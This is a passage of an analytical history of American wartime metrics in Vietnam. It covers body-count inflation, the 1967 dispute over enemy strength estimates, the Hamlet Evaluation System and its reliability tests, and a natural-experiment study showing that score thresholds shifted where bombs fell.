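The Army's reviewer found the sergeant believable. He wrote that an officer's career could depend on the count, and that the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible". According to Turse's *Civilian Killings Went Unpunished*, the reviewer urged the secretary of the Army to make sure that the demand for bodies did not encourage men to break the rules of engagement. Senior officers ended an investigation in September 1971 when it had barely started.

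Ewell left the division in April 1969, before the operation was over, to command II Field Force, then the largest American combat command in the world. Creighton Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland at MACV, called the division's performance "magnificent". The promotion showed other officers what kind of record the command admired, but it came before the sergeant's letters, so it does not prove that Abrams knew how many civilians had died.

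### Ewell and Hunt's defence

*Sharpening the Combat Edge* (Ewell and Hunt, 1974), an official Army monograph, describes how the two men combined military judgement with data and simple analysis. They denied being obsessed with the body count and wrote that their methods had ended up "'unbrutalizing' the war". Hunt told Turse and Nelson in 2006 that the division had done its best to protect civilians, and he found it unbelievable that soldiers would shoot innocent people to increase a count. He also said the division did not fire artillery near villages, but Gard's and Deagle's accounts contradict this.

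Hunt returned to the subject in a 2010 book full of statistics. HistoryNet's reviewer thought he made a compelling case for using analysis to improve tactics, with examples such as night operations and a programme to reduce injuries from booby traps. Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission* was much more critical, noting that Hunt repeatedly justified the operations as a way to accelerate pacification and that this book, unlike the 1974 monograph, did not even allude to the accusations against the division.

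The pacification figures give the defence some support. Buckley, a critic of the operation, reported that the Viet Cong's share of Kien Hoa fell from 45 to 24 percent and that officials counted some 120,000 people as newly pacified. But the Americans had driven many villagers off their land and into refugee centres. Askonas adds that pacification officials were furious with Ewell for undoing years of their work.

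Even if the gain in control was real, we would not know which of the division's methods had produced it. Ewell and Hunt conceded in their preface that they often could not tell exactly what had made their operations go so well. They could use their analysis to kill more people per patrol and still not know whether those deaths, the government troops who moved in afterwards or the flight of the villagers had weakened the Viet Cong.

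### Why missing weapons do not settle the matter

The division captured one weapon for every 14.6 people it claimed to have killed. Critics infer that many of the dead were unarmed civilians, but the number of weapons captured from the dead depends on three things:

weapons captured = fighters killed × share who were armed × share of their weapons recovered

The table assumes that every one of the 10,899 reported bodies existed and that all 748 weapons came from dead fighters.

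| Civilians among the dead | Fighters killed | Weapons per 100 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,899 | 6.9 |
| 5,000 | 5,899 | 12.7 |
| 7,000 | 3,899 | 19.2 |

Even counting 7,000 of the dead as civilians, the division captured fewer than one weapon for every five fighters it reported killed, so civilian deaths alone cannot explain the shortage of captured weapons. Either many fighters were unarmed, or the Americans failed to recover most of the fighters' weapons, or the count included some deaths that never happened.

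MACV said that many guerrillas had no firearm of their own, that weapons were easy to drop into canals and paddies, and that helicopters had done much of the killing at night, when troops could not collect rifles. Buckley answered that virtually all the Viet Cong were well armed. The Concerned Sergeant wrote that soldiers pretended weapons had fallen into canals even in the dry season, when many canals had no water. MACV's point about night attacks is more plausible, but it also weakens the body count, because if troops could not reach the dead to collect their rifles, they could not identify or count them either.

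Comparing battalions within the division is more useful than looking at the overall ratio. Deagle found that one of its ten infantry battalions, the one he served in, had captured 40 percent of the weapons. The other nine averaged less than 7 percent each. Canals and paddies can hardly explain this difference if all ten were fighting in similar country. But Deagle's battalion may have fought better-armed units, and without each battalion's body count nobody can tell whether the others were killing more unarmed people or just fewer people.

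An odd ratio of reported dead to captured weapons was at least a good reason to investigate. The brigade responsible for My Lai first reported a fierce firefight with 128 Viet Cong dead and three weapons captured, according to History Hit's *The My Lai Massacre*. That is about 43 dead for each weapon, and the soldiers had in fact met no enemy fighters.

### How a corrupt count can produce a reasonable total

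Askonas, who relies mainly on Daddis's research, thinks critics have exaggerated the inaccuracy of the body count. He estimates that the American totals were wrong by no more than 15 or 20 percent, based on what is now known about North Vietnamese losses.

*The War in Numbers* explains how widespread lying and a fairly accurate total could coexist. Fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died, it argues, did so where Americans or South Vietnamese could see and count their bodies. Disease and distant bombing killed some, and comrades carried others away. These missing dead may have balanced or outnumbered the false entries:

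reported dead = actual dead − uncounted dead + false entries

The total is right whenever the last two terms are equal. Two invented battalions show what this can conceal.

| Battalion | Enemy actually killed | Bodies counted | False entries | Reported dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Together | 140 | 60 | 80 | 140 |

Headquarters has the right total but will promote Battalion B's commander, although Battalion A killed more than twice as many of the enemy. Trends are also unreliable, since a rising count might mean more fighting, better searches or more lying. If the errors cancel out, the count can therefore serve as a rough estimate of losses over a whole war, but not as a way to compare units or judge a month's progress.

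If fewer than half of the enemy dead could be counted and the reported total was still about right, then more than half of the reported bodies had never been properly counted. Some may have been reasonable guesses about men killed by artillery, but the rest were civilians, duplicates or inventions.

Defense Department officials trusted the total less than Askonas does. Their figure for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 communist dead, but they believed it should be reduced by about 30 percent, to roughly 666,000. The original figure might still be close to the truth if the reduction was meant to remove only false entries, because the uncounted dead would then have to be added. But if it was meant to correct for all errors, the official count was 43 percent too high, well outside Askonas's margin.

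Vietnamese figures do not resolve the disagreement. *The War in Numbers* compares an American claim of 851,000 communist soldiers killed in action from 1965 to 1972 with the Vietnamese government's figures of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, and finds no obvious inconsistency. But the Vietnamese numbers are so round that they were probably rough estimates. Vietnam's defence ministry has also given a more precise figure of 849,018 military dead from 1955 to 1975, about a third of them from causes other than combat. That leaves some 566,000 combat deaths, or 866,000 if all the missing died in combat. The American claim would be 50 percent too high in the first case and slightly too low in the second, although the ministry's figure covers a longer period. This evidence is too rough to support an estimate as precise as "fifteen or twenty percent".

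Errors of that size occurred even when nobody was trying to inflate the count. MACV first recorded 9,469 South Vietnamese combat deaths for 1966, but later found that its reports had left out men who reached medical care before dying. The true number was 11,953, so MACV had missed about a fifth of its ally's dead. It probably counted enemy dead no more accurately.

### The 1967 dispute over enemy strength

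MACV's estimates of enemy strength were worse than its estimates of enemy dead. Junior officers had inflated the body count to please their superiors, but the pressure to change the enemy strength numbers came from the top of MACV.

There was a precedent in October 1963, when State Department analysts used McNamara's favourite kinds of statistics to show that the war was going badly. According to *The War in Numbers*, McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. By December he was admitting that the analysts were right.

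In January 1966, MACV listed enemy forces as 79,600 regular combat troops, 16,911 support personnel, 103,573 guerrillas and part-time militia, and 39,175 political workers. The estimate of combat troops rested on serious work, but the last two figures were hardly even guesses, despite their apparent precision. The figure for political workers did not change until October 1967. The figure for guerrillas and militia changed once, in May 1966, and then stayed the same for more than a year.

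In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the estimate of enemy political cadres and raise those for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and he blocked the change. CIA representatives argued for higher numbers at conferences that summer. Total enemy strength was well over 400,000 even on the lowest estimates MACV's analysts could justify, but journalists had already been given a figure of 297,000. McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept anything above the published figure, and one of the analysts later wrote an account of the affair titled "Being Ordered to Lie".

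Westmoreland and his deputy, Abrams, proposed leaving the militias out of the total. MACV did this in October and dropped the political workers as well. These exclusions lowered the official strength of the enemy from 295,840 to 235,852, even though the estimates for guerrillas and support troops had gone up.

A commander could reasonably argue that part-time village militiamen were not soldiers, but a platoon that killed one would presumably still have reported an enemy death. MACV would then have been subtracting his death from an estimate of enemy strength that no longer included him, which would have made the enemy appear to shrink faster than it was.

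The pressure also affected the count of regular troops, whom nobody could exclude by changing a definition. On 31 January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese army units in the South. It quietly raised the January figure to 77,800 by the end of February and to 93,501 by July, which meant the first estimate had missed about 40 percent of the men. *The War in Numbers* suggests that Washington might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if MACV had acknowledged the build-up. In 1982 Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS for $120 million over a documentary that, he said, implied he had conspired to suppress and distort intelligence. He withdrew the suit in 1985, before the jury reached a verdict.

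### Counting trucks with sensors

Sensors and computers did part of the counting on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Under a programme called Igloo White, American aircraft dropped seismic and acoustic sensors along the trail in Laos from the late 1960s. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers helped analysts estimate the position and speed of truck convoys so that pilots could attack them.

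The sensors could detect a passing truck but could not confirm that a bomb had destroyed it. The Air Force relied largely on what crews saw from the air, usually at night, and on rules about which hits counted as kills. In 1971, staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that the Air Force had claimed far more truck kills in the previous year than the number of trucks the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam.

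The claims were technically possible, because North Vietnam's allies kept sending new trucks and its mechanics repaired damaged ones, which crews could then hit again. But a truck that was back on the road after a week had only been delayed. Better sensors could help crews find more trucks without making the count of destroyed trucks more reliable, because that count still depended on tired crews judging fires from the air at night.

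## How well the hamlet scores measured control

The main measure of pacification was the share of South Vietnam's people who lived in reasonably secure places. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) lists raising this share among the goals that McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk set for Westmoreland at the Honolulu conference in February 1966. From 1967, the figure came from the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), for which American advisers graded thousands of hamlets every month.

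McNamara asked the CIA to design the system in October 1966. *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017) recounts that the agency received the order on a Monday and that McNamara approved its proposal that Friday. Under the plan, the adviser in each district would answer 191 questions about every hamlet where the government had some control. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that an average district had about 50 hamlets, so one adviser could have faced about 9,500 questions. American agencies in Saigon agreed that this was unmanageable. The version that began in January 1967 required 18 grades and 14 other answers for each hamlet, or about 1,600 entries in an average district.

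### The monthly worksheet

The 18 indicators were divided into six groups of three. Three groups covered security: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, and the strength of local defences. The other three covered development: local government, health and schooling, and the economy.

For each indicator, the adviser picked the description that best fitted the hamlet, from A (best) to E (worst). For military incidents, an A meant that nothing had happened that month in the village or on the routes to it. A C allowed for long-range fire at night, Viet Cong activity in neighbouring hamlets and occasional sniping on the routes in. An E meant that armed Viet Cong units were in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day.

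The grades went to Saigon, where a computer turned each letter into a number, from 1 for E to 5 for A, and averaged all 18 with equal weight. An average between 2.5 and 3.5 made a hamlet a C, and one between 3.5 and 4.5 made it a B. Hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled received no grades, only the label "VC". The 14 extra questions, about problems such as misconduct by friendly troops, did not affect the average.

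Officials usually counted everyone in A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure" and reported that group as a percentage of the population. Cooper and colleagues note that C hamlets were often not secure at all. The population figures were also uncertain. Belcher points out in *Sensing, Territory, Population* that South Vietnam had no reliable census, so HES itself became the only comprehensive record of how many people lived where.

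The plain average caused another problem, which an invented hamlet can illustrate:

| Month | Nine security indicators | Nine development indicators | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | all C (3) | all C (3) | 3.0 | C |
| June | all D (2) | all B (4) | 3.0 | C |

By June the Viet Cong are active in the hamlet at night and snipers often fire on the routes to it. But the government has enrolled more children in school and improved the clinic, so the hamlet's average score has not changed and Washington still counts the residents as relatively secure. Cooper and colleagues report that high development scores occasionally masked critical security problems in this way.

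### The check in 40 districts

In 1967 the Army Concept Team in Vietnam, an evaluation unit, hired Simulmatics, a private company, to find out whether the advisers' grades could be trusted. The results appeared in May 1968 as *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, by Pool, Fowler and colleagues. The researchers interviewed advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets.

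The analysts converted the interviews into two sets of HES grades, one from the villagers and one from the hamlet chiefs. They made a third by using their own judgement to choose among the villagers' and chiefs' answers. They then calculated the correlation between each set and the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

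| Source compared with the advisers | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |

Pool and colleagues stressed that they were testing reliability (whether different observers agreed), not validity (whether the observers were right). Still, agreement gives some idea of accuracy. If two people rate the same hamlets and their mistakes are unrelated, the correlation between their ratings equals the product of each one's correlation with the truth. If the advisers and analysts were equally accurate, a correlation of 0.53 between their security ratings implies that each group's ratings had a correlation of about 0.73, the square root of 0.53, with the real state of security. For development, the same calculation gives only 0.37.

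The advisers' and analysts' mistakes were probably related, however. Almost half of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source, and the analysts also relied partly on interviews with chiefs. If a chief exaggerated the safety of his hamlet to both, they would have agreed and both been wrong. The choice of hamlets, on the other hand, probably reduced agreement. It was too dangerous to send students into E or VC hamlets, and only one of the 106 hamlets was rated A. Observers tend to agree less when they compare fairly similar places, so the study may have understated how well advisers could tell a safe hamlet from one controlled by the Viet Cong.

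The study concluded that HES was "basically sound" from the national level down to the district level, partly because most of the advisers' overall ratings came within one letter of the other ratings. This is weak evidence, because the advisers came within one letter of the villagers in 68.9 percent of hamlets, and the researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8 percent. The finding that HES was reasonably reliable on security is much better supported.

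Advisers were also more optimistic than the other raters about development, though not about security. This made the plain average a worse measure than it looks, because high scores on development, the less reliable half of the worksheet, could offset low scores on security.

Some advisers seem to have been better placed than others to judge. In all nine districts with a civilian adviser, the ratings were within one letter grade of the analysts', compared with 11 of the 19 districts without one. Ratings were that close in 14 of the 16 districts where advisers spoke some Vietnamese, and in 6 of the 12 where they spoke none. The samples are small, and the Army may have sent its civilians and linguists to districts that were easier to rate. Infrequent visits are a clearer concern. Seven of the 11 advisers who thought security in their district was poor saw fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets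 in a month, so they had the least first-hand knowledge of the places where accurate grades mattered most.

Pool and colleagues recommended more language training, more civilian advisers and a clearer manual. They suggested that advisers put an asterisk beside any grade they had changed because they had learned more about the hamlet, not because the hamlet itself had changed. They also proposed studying five or six hamlets in depth to find out whether the advisers or the villagers were right about development.

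### Pressure to report gains

Infantry officers in Vietnam knew that a high body count could help their careers. HES advisers apparently had much less reason to inflate their grades, at least in 1967. Only one of the 40 told the researchers that he considered how his superior would react. Two said the Vietnamese district chief had pressed them to change a rating and that they had refused. Province-level staff all denied judging advisers by whether their hamlets improved.

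People seldom admit to inflating grades, even anonymously, so the comparison of ratings is better evidence. If advisers had been inflating their security grades, they should have been more optimistic about security than the chiefs and analysts, but they were not. Advisers in three of the four military regions also had little to gain from inflating grades, because commanders there hardly used HES except to prepare briefings.

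Advisers raised grades far more often than they lowered them. The study's tables of monthly changes, averaged by province, show at least five rises for every fall. Pool and colleagues thought most of the changes were too small to suggest that advisers wanted to show progress, though they accepted that some declines might have gone unreported. Pacification may really have been advancing in 1967. Advisers may also have noticed a new school more readily than the quiet return of a Viet Cong tax collector. Pool and colleagues warned that pressure to show progress could grow as HES became more important, and advised the Army to reward candour and accuracy instead.

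### The Tet Offensive

The study's fieldwork began in August 1967, so its favourable verdict applies to HES before the Tet Offensive. After the attacks, the national figure fell from about two thirds of the population to about 60 percent, so advisers were willing to report losses when they were obvious. The figure had more than recovered by the end of 1968.

HES had given little warning of the offensive. Advisers graded a hamlet on Viet Cong activity in and around it, so they had no reason to lower the grade when troops passed through quietly on their way to attack a town. The system was built for the countryside, and Cooper and colleagues write that pacification officials had shown little concern for the cities until the offensive struck them. Even an accurate figure for the share of people in secure hamlets could therefore be a poor guide to the danger facing the government.

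The recovery did not restore confidence in the figures. Hunt writes in *New Directions* that the Nixon White House thought HES findings vague and knew that claims based on them met with scepticism. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme until 1968, later replied that critics objected less to HES itself than to people who used its totals simplistically to claim progress. He admitted that this complaint held much truth.

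### Facts in place of grades

Officials tried to fix the system with a major revision, HES-70, which they ran alongside the original for six months before it took over in January 1970. They complained mainly that the original depended on the personal judgement of more than 250 advisers, so a C in one district might be a B in another. Many descriptions also combined several conditions, so an adviser whose hamlet had sniping on the roads but no night fire had to decide which letter fitted best. And because HES rated only hamlets, it ignored large areas of land between them.

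Under HES-70, the adviser answered factual questions about hamlets and villages instead of giving grades, and a computer in Saigon calculated the scores. *Data Appendix*, a guide to the coding of data from the war, reproduces several questions that appear to come from the revised version. One was whether the village had uncultivated farmland and, if so, whether bad security was the main reason. Another was what share of households needed help to subsist, with answer ranges such as 10 to 40 percent. In 1971 officials added a glossary that defined "sporadically" as one to three times a month and "regularly" as more than half the time.

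The scoring used Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that a hamlet is equally likely to be secure or insecure before the adviser answers anything. The rule multiplies the odds that it is insecure by the following ratio for each answer:

chance of this answer in an insecure hamlet ÷ chance of this answer in a secure hamlet

With invented figures, three answers might work like this:

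| Answer | Chance if insecure | Chance if secure | Probability that the hamlet is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields lie idle because of bad security | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The school is open | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| Nobody fired a shot this month | 50% | 80% | 79% |

The idle fields multiply the odds by six. The open school makes no difference, because in this example schools are as common in insecure hamlets as in secure ones. A plain average would have let the school offset the idle fields, and this method can prevent that masking. Surviving records suggest that officials also came to report security separately. The US National Archives guide *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) ASCII Rendered Files* describes summary files from the 1971 version that graded places by the security of their population.

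HES-70 moved much of the personal judgement from the advisers to the designers, who had to decide how likely each answer was in a secure hamlet and in an insecure one. This made districts easier to compare, since everyone's answers went through the same formula, but a mistake in the formula would now affect scores across the whole country.

Advisers were not supposed to be able to work out how their answers affected the score. Cooper and colleagues thought this secrecy worked, making the score hard to manipulate. But an adviser who did not know what had lowered a hamlet's score did not know what to fix. Cooper and colleagues recommended keeping an objective system like HES but adding written assessments by well-qualified observers.

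### Whether the grades matched the pattern of violence

Much better evidence of validity came decades later, in Kalyvas and Kocher's *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009). They used HES data to compare violence against civilians with how much control each side had over an area. Their data included ratings of villages as well as hamlets, which suggests that they come from the revised system.

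Kalyvas had already developed a theory of where such killings should occur. An armed group that wants to kill particular opponents needs local people to identify them. The group has few opponents left to kill where it has complete control, and potential informers stay quiet for fear of revenge where the two sides are evenly matched. Selective killing should therefore be most common where a group is dominant but not completely secure. A group has few informers in an area where it has hardly any presence, so if it attacks there at all, it is more likely to use bombs and shells that kill indiscriminately.

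Kalyvas and Kocher found that insurgents in Vietnam killed selectively mainly where they had predominant but not full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas the insurgents dominated most. There was less violence in the most contested areas.

Insurgent killings were most common in hamlets graded a little above the bottom of the scale, as the theory predicts. That pattern is hard to explain by careless or biased grading. Killings would have been spread fairly evenly across the grades if the grades had been mostly noise, and insurgent killings would have been most common at the very bottom if advisers had given low grades to any hamlet where people had been murdered. The finding about indiscriminate violence is weaker evidence that the grades measured control, because advisers might have marked a hamlet down after seeing it bombed.

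The test is not fully independent if the same advisers reported both the violence and the facts used to set the grades. The test also concerns control rather than loyalty. In Kalyvas's theory, people cooperate with whichever side can protect or punish them, so the killings would have followed the same pattern even if nearly every villager had privately supported the Viet Cong.

The results also cast doubt on the original indicator for military incidents. In 1967, advisers gave a hamlet an A on this indicator if the month had been quiet. Kalyvas and Kocher warn against using violent events as a simple indicator of conflict, because contested places can be quiet too. American officials had a similar problem with an earlier reporting system. In Quang Nam province, a South Vietnamese regiment would camp in a district for a few weeks, attacks would drop, and headquarters would record an improvement.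 Attacks rose sharply again when the regiment left.

### Refugees

The national percentage could also rise without any hamlet becoming safer. In a hypothetical province of 100,000 people, half live in secure hamlets. Shelling drives 20,000 people from the insecure hamlets into a camp near the provincial capital. The camp counts as secure, so the province's secure share rises from 50 to 70 percent, although the government has not gained control of any more hamlets and the refugees may blame it for the loss of their homes.

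Feichtinger (2022) studied how officials collected and processed HES data, and concludes in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that the system could not adequately capture refugee movements. This is a serious fault because moving people was sometimes the policy. The historian Sam Vong found that the South Vietnamese government tried to use forced displacement from insecure to secure zones for pacification, according to a summary of his research in START's *Counterinsurgency Data Portal*. Refugees may also explain part of the gain that officials reported in Kien Hoa during Operation Speedy Express.

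The worksheet asked what share of a hamlet's residents were refugees, and the advisers' answers agreed fairly well with those of the hamlet chiefs (a correlation of 0.53). The system therefore held some of the information needed to interpret the national figure. But Feichtinger finds that policymakers embraced only the highly aggregated results, even as the revisions refined the underlying data. He argues that the figures also helped to justify deep interventions in rural society. The military also used the scores to help choose bombing targets.

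### What villagers thought

Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors". Electronic sensors could detect trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail but not a farmer's opinion of the government, so the military used officers to turn village life into data that a computer could read. Most advisers spoke little Vietnamese and depended on local officials and interpreters. A RAND analyst who studied the advisers in 1964 reported that they often dismissed their Vietnamese colleagues as lazy or devious. Belcher believes the designers of HES hoped standard scores would reduce the effect of this prejudice.

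Belcher argues that once a villager's experience had passed through an interpreter, an official and an American officer, the resulting data had only a tenuous connection with reality. This is too harsh a judgment of the security data, since advisers and other observers agreed fairly well about events such as attacks and sniping, but it is about right for the data on villagers' views of their government. The correlation between advisers' and villagers' ratings was exactly zero for how well the government ran the hamlet and 0.05 for how well it responded to people's wishes. Advisers also complained that they had no way to record on the worksheet whether people were loyal.

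The Americans tried to fill this gap with opinion polls, called the Pacification Attitude Analysis System. A unit in Saigon, the Pacification Studies Group, sent Vietnamese teams to selected districts, either to repeat the HES questions or to ask residents about their attitudes and compare the answers with the ratings. Repeating the questions was a good way to catch careless advisers. The polls were harder to interpret, because villagers in a hamlet full of government troops had good reason to praise the government to pollsters they didn't know. If the polls and the scores agreed, both might have been measuring control. Disagreement would have been more informative, especially if people complained in places that HES rated as secure.

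The worksheet asked about misconduct by American and South Vietnamese troops and about military operations that had turned residents against them. Pool and colleagues compared the advisers' answers to these two questions with those of the villagers, the chiefs and the analysts, and every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09. Some villagers may have been afraid to accuse soldiers, and serious incidents may have been too rare in these hamlets to produce much correlation. But if the advisers' answers were as poor as these correlations suggest, an adviser could report fairly accurately to Saigon whether the Viet Cong had attacked a hamlet and still have little idea whether his own side had turned its residents against the government.

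## Natural experiments in Vietnam and Colombia

Records and testimony can show that soldiers killed civilians while their commanders were demanding high body counts, but not how many of those civilians would have lived if nobody had been counting. Two groups of economists have used statistics to study such questions. One used a natural experiment to find out what happened in Vietnam when planners bombed hamlets because of their security scores. A natural experiment is an accident of rules or geography that, in this case, leads an army to treat similar places differently. The other group studied the Colombian army, which rewarded soldiers for kills, so its evidence concerns the effects of rewarding a count rather than acting on a score. Neither study tests AI, since people wrote the formula behind the hamlet scores and Colombian soldiers chose their own victims.

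### How rounding changed where bombs fell

American planners bombed dangerous places more than safe ones, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets reveals little about the effects of bombing. If the Viet Cong were more active in the bombed hamlets, the bombs might have driven people into the insurgency, or planners might have targeted places where it was already growing. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) got around this problem by using the arithmetic of HES-70, the version of the Hamlet Evaluation System that calculated scores from advisers' factual answers.

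HES-70 turned the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 (E) to 5 (A). The computer rounded each score to a whole number, and planners never saw the decimals. Two hamlets scoring 3.49 and 3.51 were almost equally secure, but the computer printed a C for the first and a B for the second. American or South Vietnamese fire struck near hamlets at the bottom of the B range in about 25 percent of months, and near hamlets at the top of the C range in about 30 percent.

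This example simplifies the procedure. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, calculated a score for each group, rounded the scores and then combined them two or three at a time. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down. For example, it rounded 4.7 and 4.49 to 5 and 4 and combined them into a 4, but it rounded 4.7 and 4.5 to 5 and 5 and combined them into a 5.

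The computer never saved the decimals, so Dell and Querubin recalculated them. They found the advisers' answers on data tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and the program's probabilities in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The papers show that parts of the formula were arbitrary. For one group of questions, the designers had asked officers in the field to estimate the probabilities. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. Different officers would have produced slightly different thresholds, so which side a borderline hamlet fell on was close to accidental.

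A hamlet's printed letter grade for security could influence bombing because more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time information. Corps commanders planned most attacks in advance to use up a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions when assigning a mission. The military then cut this procedure back so that they could assign more missions. Hamlet security was one of several factors planners considered, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

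Across all the thresholds, hamlets just below the line came under fire in a larger share of months during the next quarter than hamlets just above it, by 5.4 percentage points. The average share was 28 percent. The advisers recorded air strikes and artillery fire together, so "bombing" is a slight simplification here too. Dell and Querubin think aircraft explain most of the difference, since the score had no visible effect on where ground troops operated in the following quarter.

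### Ruling out other explanations

During a trial period in 1969, the computer calculated the new scores but nobody sent them to planners, which gave Dell and Querubin a placebo test. If borderline hamlets with lower scores were bombed more for some other reason, they should have been bombed more in 1969 too. Instead, the share of months in which they came under fire was 1.6 percentage points lower than for hamlets just above the line, a difference small enough to be chance. Given the usual margin of error, the true share in 1969 could have been about 2 points higher than for hamlets above the line, but was unlikely to be 5.4 points higher, as it was once planners had the scores.

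Hamlets on the two sides of the thresholds had also suffered similar numbers of Viet Cong attacks from 1964 to 1969. Because the formula was secret, advisers could not adjust a favoured hamlet's score to move it across a threshold. In the quarter after a score came out, the score had no detectable effect on American or South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams. Bombing is therefore the most likely reason for any later differences in life between the hamlets.

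### What the bombing did

To estimate the effect of bombing, Dell and Querubin in essence divided the difference in an outcome at the threshold by the difference in bombing. From the date of the score until the American withdrawal, hamlets just below the line came under fire in 4.4 percentage points more months. The estimates imply that they were also about 4.5 points more likely to have an active squad of local guerrillas. That is about 1.03 points of extra guerrilla activity for each extra point of bombing. The average hamlet came under fire in 26 percent of months, so moving from no bombing to the average raises the chance of a guerrilla squad by

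1.03 × 26 ≈ 27 percentage points

The table gives this result and several others. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, worked out from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing (points) | Approximate range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active local guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
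| Viet Cong attack during the month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Village government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

The direction of these results is much more certain than their size. The presence of a guerrilla squad might have become anywhere from 5 to 49 points more likely. The rounding also changed bombing by only 4.4 points, so estimating the effect of 26 points means multiplying the observed difference by about six and assuming that each extra month of bombing does as much harm as the last. If the first few strikes did most of the damage, the effect of average bombing would be smaller than the estimate in the table.

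The result for guerrilla squads is particularly informative because their members came from the village itself, whereas an increase in activity by the Viet Cong's regular units might have reflected units moving in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also looked at other villages within 10 kilometres and found little sign that they became safer when a nearby village was bombed.

The most plausible explanation is that the bombing angered survivors. Half the bombs from a common American bomber, the F-105, landed more than 447 feet from the target, far enough to miss guerrillas and hit civilians. RAND researchers interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors between 1964 and 1968, and the volunteers among them were more likely than the conscripts to report grievances against the government. The volunteers were also more likely to have faced economic hardship, so bombing may also have helped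 recruitment by making people poorer, but the economic effects found in the study are weaker and slower to appear.

The same advisers recorded both the bombing and most of its supposed effects, so an adviser who wanted more air strikes could have exaggerated the Viet Cong presence in places that aircraft had already hit. Other records make it unlikely that exaggeration explains all of the estimated effects. Villagers just below the thresholds told South Vietnamese pollsters that they saw more Viet Cong terrorism, and army records show more American operations near the bombed hamlets in later years. The South Vietnamese kept collecting HES data for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security did not detectably change.

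Reported enemy deaths also rose near the bombed hamlets. The Detroit testimony and Kinnard's survey suggest that those reports are unreliable, but a commander who trusted them would have concluded that the bombing was working. Meanwhile, the insurgency was gaining members in the same places and the government was losing its ability to collect taxes.

### The loop between scores and strikes

Bombing made a hamlet less secure, so the advisers' next set of answers lowered its score, which made further bombing more likely. Suppose extra strikes push the hamlet with 3.49 down to 3.3 by the next quarter. It is still a C, but it now needs a larger improvement to become a B, while its neighbour at 3.51 has kept its B and been bombed less.

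This loop seems to have maintained the gap in bombing without widening it. The gap was 5.4 points in the first quarter and averaged 4.4 points over the rest of the American war. But a planner who checked the scores against later events would have seen that hamlets with a C later had more trouble than hamlets with a B, and might have taken this as proof that the grades predicted danger well, even though bombing had caused some of the trouble.

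The study isolates the effect of air strikes that planners ordered because of an HES-70 score, and the fault it reveals is their belief that bombing was the right response to a low one. Bombing would still have driven villagers towards the Viet Cong even if HES-70 had measured security perfectly. The study did not test whether anyone gained by reporting a high or low score.

### Which hamlets the results describe

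The estimates apply to places where a letter grade could change the decision to bomb. Planners with good information about a Viet Cong headquarters would have bombed it whatever the grade, so the estimates don't show whether well-informed strikes also backfired. The study also excludes the ungraded hamlets under full Viet Cong control, about 3 percent of the monthly records.

Most of the evidence comes from fairly safe hamlets. About 35 percent of the observations lie near the line between A and B, and 46 percent near the line between B and C. Only 3 percent lie near the line between D and E, where the share of months with bombing changed most, from about 55 to nearly 75 percent. Bombs dropped near fairly safe hamlets probably hit fewer guerrillas and more people who had not yet taken a side, so the average effect may exaggerate what bombing did in insurgent strongholds.

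Heavy firepower has not backfired everywhere. Dell and Querubin cite research by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in Chechen villages after Russian forces shelled them. Lyall argued that the villages were shelled nearly at random, partly because the gunners were often drunk. The Vietnamese result is strong evidence about borderline hamlets between 1970 and 1972, but it does not establish a general rule about bombing.

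### The army and the marines

Dell and Querubin also compared the two sides of a boundary between military regions. The Marine Corps commanded Corps I, the northernmost region, and the army commanded Corps II, just to the south. The marines put small units into villages to work with local militias, and built schools and hospitals. The army relied on search-and-destroy raids and heavy firepower. The army judged its performance mainly by the body count, the ratio of enemy to American deaths, days of large operations and ammunition fired, while the marines measured theirs by what they put into pacification.

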